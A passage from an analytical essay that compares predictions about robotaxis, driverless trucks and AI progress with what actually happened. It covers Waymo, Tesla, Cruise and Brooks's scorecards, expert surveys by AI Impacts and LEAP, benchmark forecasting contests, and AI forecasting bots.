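Waymo's record is better than Tesla's, mainly on short-range promises, but its big targets of 2018 were badly wrong. The 20,000 Jaguars were due in the first two years of production, and in May 2018 Waymo also announced a deal for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its known fleet in September 2026 was under 5 per cent of the combined 82,000 cars.

The predicted number of rides per car was also too high. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 per car. Waymo's present fleet, at half a million rides a week, averages about 19 per car per day. At that rate, 20,000 Jaguars would have provided fewer than 400,000 rides a day. Better driving software would do little to raise the rate, which depends mostly on traffic, charging, trip length and demand.

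By contrast, Waymo has generally started service in the cities it named a year ahead. It offered rides in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised. It promised service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando for 2026, and it has opened in all five and several more.

Waymo's broader goals for 2026 look out of reach. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said that new funding would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. Hong reports that by the end of October it was in 15 American cities, with another 15 listed as "up next". It had added about nine cities in nine months and needed at least twelve more in the remaining two. London and Tokyo were still plans in early December. Waymo had also aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in December it was providing a little over half that.

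Waymo had some reason to think its ride target was achievable when it set it. Its annual rides had more than tripled in 2025, and to meet the target it needed only to multiply its weekly rides by two and a half. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket offers a steadier comparison. Brooks calculates that its launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for any complex technology. At that rate Waymo would reach a million rides a week in early 2029, about two years late.

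### Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Baidu

Ford planned a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals. It invested in a start-up called Argo AI, then closed it in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said at the time that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. The company moved engineers to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

In 2021 General Motors told investors that its subsidiary Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. By October 2023 Cruise was running a driverless service in San Francisco and opening in other cities. That month, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about six metres, trapped underneath, as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. General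 Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

Nissan began selling a hands-off motorway driving system in Japan in 2019, but the driver has to keep watching the road. It now plans a driverless service there for the 2027 financial year.

Baidu eventually did what it had promised for 2018 and became one of the world's largest robotaxi operators. In November 2021 it set a target of 65 cities by 2025, but in October 2025 it reported 22.

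### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that a computer would struggle with tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic, because nobody could write down all the rules. Six years later Google disclosed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people on board to take over. Levy and Murnane were right about the difficulty of writing rules but did not foresee how much a machine could learn from examples.

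Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who thinks robots need a sense of touch, is the most useful sceptic to examine because he dated his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions running to 2050 and promised to score them every year. In most, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In some he gave a year by which it would happen, and in a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

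| Prediction | Brooks's date | Events so far | His score | A plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | No earlier than 2021 | Cruise charged for rides from 2022 | Right | Right |
| The same, with any pick-up and drop-off point | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Does not really count | Much too pessimistic |
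| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind | Right, called early | Very probably right |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models | Right | Doubtful |

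The date in the first row is 2022 in Brooks's original post and 2021 in his later scorecards, but the result is the same. The early calls come from his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in July 2026. For the 50 cities, he relaxed his definition to include services with remote help, because he still did not think Waymo could grow fivefold in 2027.

The second row has caused the most argument. Brooks accepts that Waymo's service looks and feels like what he had predicted for 2032, but he created a special category for it, "hemming and hawing", because people help the cars remotely. In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, a reader called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". Others replied that the companies were the ones stretching the rules, because they did not reveal how often staff helped. In the previous year's thread, *Predictions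 Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a reader complained that the standard was so vague that perhaps nothing Waymo did would meet it.

Waymo's California filings now largely settle this. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. That was a reasonable guess, because Cruise's cars had needed help about every five miles in 2023. Waymo's need it about once every 206 miles, which is almost 14 hours of driving at an average of 15 miles an hour. Bhelkey had conceded that needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would disqualify a car from being called driverless. By that test Waymo's cars are driverless, and Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic.

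He has a better defence in his original post, where he wrote that his milestones refer to "viable sustainable businesses" and not to demonstrations. No one outside Alphabet knows whether Waymo's rides make money, even in its oldest cities. He also complains, fairly, that the car often drops him somewhere other than his house, so passengers can't choose their stops entirely freely. But if he had scored the row on profit, he would have had to explain why robotaxis could be everywhere in San Francisco and still not meet his milestone.

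The last row bears directly on scaling. Large language models are a big thing, and Brooks takes credit for the timing while admitting that he did not know what the big thing would be. But he had expected something to replace deep learning, and these models are deep neural networks trained on more data with more compute.

Brooks's scoring also favours caution. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as right even if the event never happens, so anyone who picks distant years will score well for decades. Brooks admits that he was too optimistic overall, for example about electric cars, but this hardly affects the score. A reader in the 2025 thread suggested using a forecasting platform, where somebody else decides the outcome.

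Some of his later remarks have proved less accurate than his table. In January 2023 he expected progress to be "even slower than I thought five years ago", according to Slashdot, but within two years Waymo was running the service he had predicted for 2032. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). No such winter had come by December 2026, though the fall in chip stocks makes the warning look less odd than it did a year ago. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's cars without steering wheels were years away from any realistic deployment, but they began carrying paying passengers in Austin that September.

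Sceptics who grade their own predictions deserve the same caution as chief executives. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. His forecast that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 has held up at least for Optimus.

### Why the dates slipped

The most common technical mistake was to underestimate rare cases. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 10 miles and its developer cuts failures tenfold every two years. After two years, it fails once in 100 miles. Ninety per cent of the failures have gone, most short demonstrations succeed, and the work seems nearly finished. But reaching one failure in 1.5 million miles, about how often Waymo's cars are in a crash with an injury, would take over eight more years at the same fast pace. Musk understood the problem in 2017, when he said that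 nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand, but he still expected it to be solved in two years.

The missed dates are consistent with scaling, since a power law predicts that progress will slow in the later stages. They are evidence against promising a completion date on the basis of early progress. The failures would count against scaling if they had stopped becoming rarer while data and models kept growing, but Tesla does not publish the figures needed to check this.

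The oldest missed deadlines are even weaker evidence about large models, because hardly anyone was using such models to drive at the time. Tesla relied heavily on hand-written driving rules until early 2024, when it gave most customers a version that uses a single network for everything from camera input to steering. The deadlines it has missed since then are a fairer test, and it missed some of them by less time than the earlier ones.

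Other forecasters mistook a demonstration for a product. Ernst Dickmanns's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987. Brooks watched a talk about it that year, rode in Google's car in 2012, and now takes Waymo taxis at home in San Francisco. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse the speeds of four processes. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, hype can build within months, mass adoption takes 20 years or more even for software, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years.

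Brooks's numbers fit cars better than software. Developers estimated in 2026 that agents wrote nearly half of their code, four years after the first popular coding assistant went on sale. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". The reader was closer to right about software, but robots are more like cars. In a talk called *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025), he described a golden age for robot deployments, thanks to cheap cameras, motors and batteries developed for phones and scooters. He objects to treating a video as proof that a product is near. Delays between a demo and a product show how long deployment takes, which scaling laws do not predict.

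Companies also have financial reasons to name early dates. Tesla has sold its self-driving package since 2016, and buyers paid in advance for capabilities it did not yet have. Ehsan puts the company's market value at $1.68 trillion, about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027, and much of that value depends on driverless cars. Musk has faced few consequences for being wrong. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by investors over his statements after Tesla's lawyers called them "corporate puffery", vague optimism that no reasonable investor relies on. A date that helps to sell cars or shares is weak evidence of what engineers believe, so missing it reveals little about their methods.

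Accidents and regulation account for some delays but are only an excuse for others. In the Cruise crash, the car misidentified what had happened and moved when it should have stayed still. This was a technical failure in a rare situation, of the kind that more data and better models are supposed to reduce. Cruise's lack of candour and General Motors' unwillingness to keep funding it also contributed to its later closure.

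Musk has blamed regulators in advance since 2016, when he said they would need at least a year after Tesla had solved the problem. But Texas let companies run driverless cars without a special state permit from 2017 and did not pass a law requiring one until 2025. Tesla ran no service there until June of that year. In California, according to Lambert, Tesla still uses safety drivers because it does not want to give the state the data that a higher level of automation would require. The Cybercab may face a real legal obstacle, since American rules require a brake pedal. An exemption would cover up to 2,500 vehicles, but trend.at reports that Tesla did not apply for one and instead certified that the car complies.

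Tesla's missed dates since 2019 do count against a strong version of the scaling argument. Tesla argued that its software would soon drive without supervision almost everywhere because its customers' cars collected far more data than any rival's. The cars did collect the data, but seven years later the service is still confined to parts of a few cities. More data from ordinary driving was not enough to achieve unsupervised driving quickly, though it may still be enough given more time. The second quarter of 2027 will be a better test than any earlier date, because Tesla now has large networks, billions of miles of supervised driving and a service running in states that allow it. If customers' cars still cannot join that service by then, regulation will be a weak explanation.

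## Expert surveys and forecasting contests

Chief executives who predict when self-driving cars or robots will arrive usually have them to sell. University researchers, professional forecasters and hobbyists have less to gain from predicting an early date, and since 2016 several organisations have collected their dated predictions. People often summarise the record by saying that AI systems reach good test scores sooner than experts predict, but working products arrive later.

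### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the 2023 survey, it contacted authors from six publications and conferences instead of two and offered each person $50. Its blog listed no newer survey at the start of 2026.

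*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey method, which changed little afterwards. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being able to do a task. The other half estimated the probability that it could do so by fixed dates, such as 10 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent as the forecast.

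Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A whole job, such as truck driver, counted as automatable only when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The forecasts are therefore about ability, so a truck driver's job could count as automatable while every haulage company still employed drivers.

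| Task | Date expected in 2016 | First done |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023, arguable now |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by then |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | 2023 |
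| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Arguably 2026 |

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander judged which tasks AI had done by 2023. Several are hard to score because of their wording. One requires a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Generalist AI's robot has folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but laundry also includes fitted sheets. In 2016, the typical respondent who named years was 90 per cent sure that a robot would be able to do the task by 2026.

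The Angry Birds forecast has the opposite problem. A top laboratory might have been able to beat the game within a year, but few laboratories were interested in it, and a scorer can only see what they actually did.

The truck question leaves unclear whether the job includes securing a load, checking the tyres or backing into a crowded yard. A truck that drives itself only between two motorway depots would not do all of that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the published version of the later surveys. It reports that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than the 2016 respondents, who had forecast 2027.

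In mathematics, the predicted dates were far too late. An earlier version of the same paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reports that respondents in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). A strict scorer could object that the question required a solution without further human input, and Alpöge guided the approach.

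None of the robots described earlier can wire a new house. The 2023 respondents expected a robot to do so in 17 years, sooner than they expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper from a one-sentence question (19 years) or routinely prove publishable theorems (22 years).

### Two verdicts on the same answers

Alexander found the 2016 respondents impressively accurate. By his count, AI achieved six tasks later than they had expected and six earlier. The 2022 respondents did badly on the same tasks, with nine achieved before their predicted dates and none after. AI had already achieved three of the nine when AI Impacts sent out the questions. For example, respondents expected a computer to beat professional poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five more within months of the survey, though respondents had put them four to ten years away.

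Alexander suspects that people name whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. If they did only that, every forecast date would have moved six years between the two surveys, but the median date moved three.

Alexander's praise for the 2016 group depends partly on which answers he used. He used the answers from people who named years, while Grace and colleagues combined both forms of the question and got mostly later dates. Alexander counts the 2023 forecast for the history essay as exactly right, but the combined forecast was 2026. For sorting unfamiliar pictures into classes, one form of the question gave 2020 and the other gave 2026. AI could do it in 2021.

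In February 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 answers using the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The respondents scored 0.21. They had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and ten were. A forecast of 31 per cent for every task would also have scored about 0.21, although nobody knew that percentage in advance, and the scoring method rounded the respondents' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse. Still, they deserve more credit for judging the overall pace than for identifying which tasks would be achieved first. Text and code advanced faster than they had expected, while games and robots advanced more slowly.

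### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores through the platform Hypermind. One was for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by mid-2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. A Google model scored 50.3 per cent in June 2022. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt acknowledged that progress had been much faster than predicted.

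The forecasters expected a score of 57 per cent on the exam questions of MMLU, and Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent. Of the other two results, the score on a video test was close to its forecast, and the score on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images was somewhat below its forecast.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt admits that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress. Their mistake was partly understandable, because the paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and argued that better methods would be needed. Google's model was large, but Google had also trained it on a great deal of mathematical text and used the most common answer from many attempts. Nobody could have predicted the effects of these two methods by extrapolating scores from model size.

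In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions). The median specialist expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

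Later forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with the best scores at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research and fairly close on one of software repair. They underestimated progress on simple computer use (60 per cent predicted, 72.6 achieved) and on Cybench, a hacking test (62 predicted, 82 achieved). These forecasters had several years of fast progress to learn from and were predicting only one year ahead.

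### Are experts too slow on scores and too fast on products?

The table counts only forecasts whose outcomes are known. A forecast date counts as about right if it was within a year of the event, or if the event fell between the dates given in answer to the two forms of the question. A forecast score counts as about right if it was close to the actual score. For the 2016 survey, the table includes the computer tasks that AI had done by 2023 or was forecast to have done by then. It omits the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks.

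| Forecasts | Too late or too low | About right | Too early or too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, 2016 survey | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Benchmarks for 2022, Hypermind | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, the Institute's tournament | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benchmarks for 2025 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Robot tasks, 2016 survey | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 24 forecasts about computer tasks, 12 were too cautious, eight were about right and four were too optimistic. The four that were too optimistic concerned Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and the altered images. These results support the first half of the summary, but less strongly than the count alone would, because one product, ChatGPT, settled several of the questions at once.

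Expert surveys and forecasting contests give very little support to the belief that experts expect products too early. Only the questions about laundry and LEGO support it, and both concern what a laboratory could do, so neither is a forecast of a product. The belief comes mostly from company deadlines.

Some independent forecasts of products were cautious. S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* predicted in September 2023 that autonomous driving would not be in widespread use for another decade. Three years later, Waymo's service areas cover under 2 per cent of American urban land, so the forecast has held so far. It may still fail, and "widespread" is vague enough to make it hard to judge. Rodney Brooks, who was also not forecasting a product of his own, was about eight years too pessimistic about robotaxis.

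Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions and earn points for accuracy, has a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts scored 0.88 points better on AI questions, and 1.25 points better on all questions, than the simple formula applied earlier to Musk's record. Its forecasts were therefore useful on AI, but less so than on other subjects. These figures don't separate driverless cars from other AI questions, or products from test scores, so they can't settle the matter either.

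### Who answers, and what they think the question means

The surveys' response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. This biases the results only if the researchers who didn't respond hold different views. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent as likely. The surveys thus underrepresent the people closest to the largest models. But citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI.

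Some forecasts varied widely with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. The two groups' forecasts for truck driving differed by less than half a year, perhaps because a self-driving truck is easier to picture than a machine that can do everything.

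The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who named years put a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those given fixed dates put it 34 years away. The combined estimate was 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the estimate was 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that respondents think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. If so, the gap of almost 70 years partly reflects their expectations about robots.

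The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. In its first report, the Institute reported that experts saw a 28 per cent chance of slow AI progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose the slow scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 28 per cent of the panel to choose the slow scenario.

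*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out a mistake, and the Institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The same critic recalls that in an earlier Institute survey on existential risk, a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

A large panel also contains fewer independent opinions than members. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters usually forecast similar progress, with experts expecting more where they differ. Both groups follow the same news and see the same benchmark charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be. Some panelists also have commercial interests, as 57 of the 277 experts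 in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) worked in industry.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that condition about a year after the report appeared. The median expert had thought such a result more likely than not, but few of these experts can have expected it so soon.

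### Machines as forecasters

AI models now make such forecasts too, and they have quickly caught up with people. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question, with a margin of error of about nine points. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

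Other comparisons have had similar results. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd among 1,130 people in the site's spring 2026 cup (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026), and AI systems took the top two places in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on a separate benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

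These contests mostly use questions whose answers will be known within months, because nobody can score a 2035 forecast yet. A bot that predicts next quarter's news as well as a professional may be no better at predicting when household robots will arrive. It has also learned from much the same articles as the human experts, so it may repeat their shared mistakes.

### Current forecasts for cars, trucks and robots

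One LEAP question, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), is when self-driving cars will account for 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips. In the panel's first round, the median expert expected them to reach 20 per cent by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12 per cent by then.

If Americans take about 60 million such trips a week, Waymo's half a million are under 1 per cent of them. Reaching 20 per cent would take 12 million a week, 24 times as many, which means driverless rides would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year for four years. Waymo's annual rides more than tripled in 2025, but its weekly rides have grown by little more than a quarter since February 2026. The experts' date looks too early unless Tesla or another company grows very fast. If the share hasn't reached 20 per cent by then, that would be much better evidence for the second half of the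 summary than the laundry case is.

Forecasts for the 2030s differ widely. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts that large robotaxi services will stay in selected cities for the next decade, and that new private cars will offer mainly driver assistance through 2035 and beyond. Goldman Sachs (2026) expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 cars in 2025 to about 6 million in 2035, which means almost doubling every year. At 38 per cent a year, the rate at which Falcon 9 launches grew, the fleet would reach only about 175,000. Goldman Sachs does business with the companies whose growth it predicts, so its figure belongs near the top of the range.

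The bank also expects driverless trucks to become cheaper per mile than trucks with drivers in the United States in 2028. The AI Impacts question requires machines to be both cheaper and better than people. If the trucks also drive better than people, and a scorer ignores loading, the 2016 researchers' forecast for truck driving may prove about a year too early.

Forecasts for robots are older and vaguer. Respondents to the 2022 survey expected laundry folding and LEGO assembly to be feasible in 2027. Respondents in 2023 expected wiring a new house, probably the best proxy for general-purpose robot ability, to be feasible in 2040. They gave a 10 per cent chance of automating every occupation by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Both surveys took place before GEN-1 and π0.7 existed.
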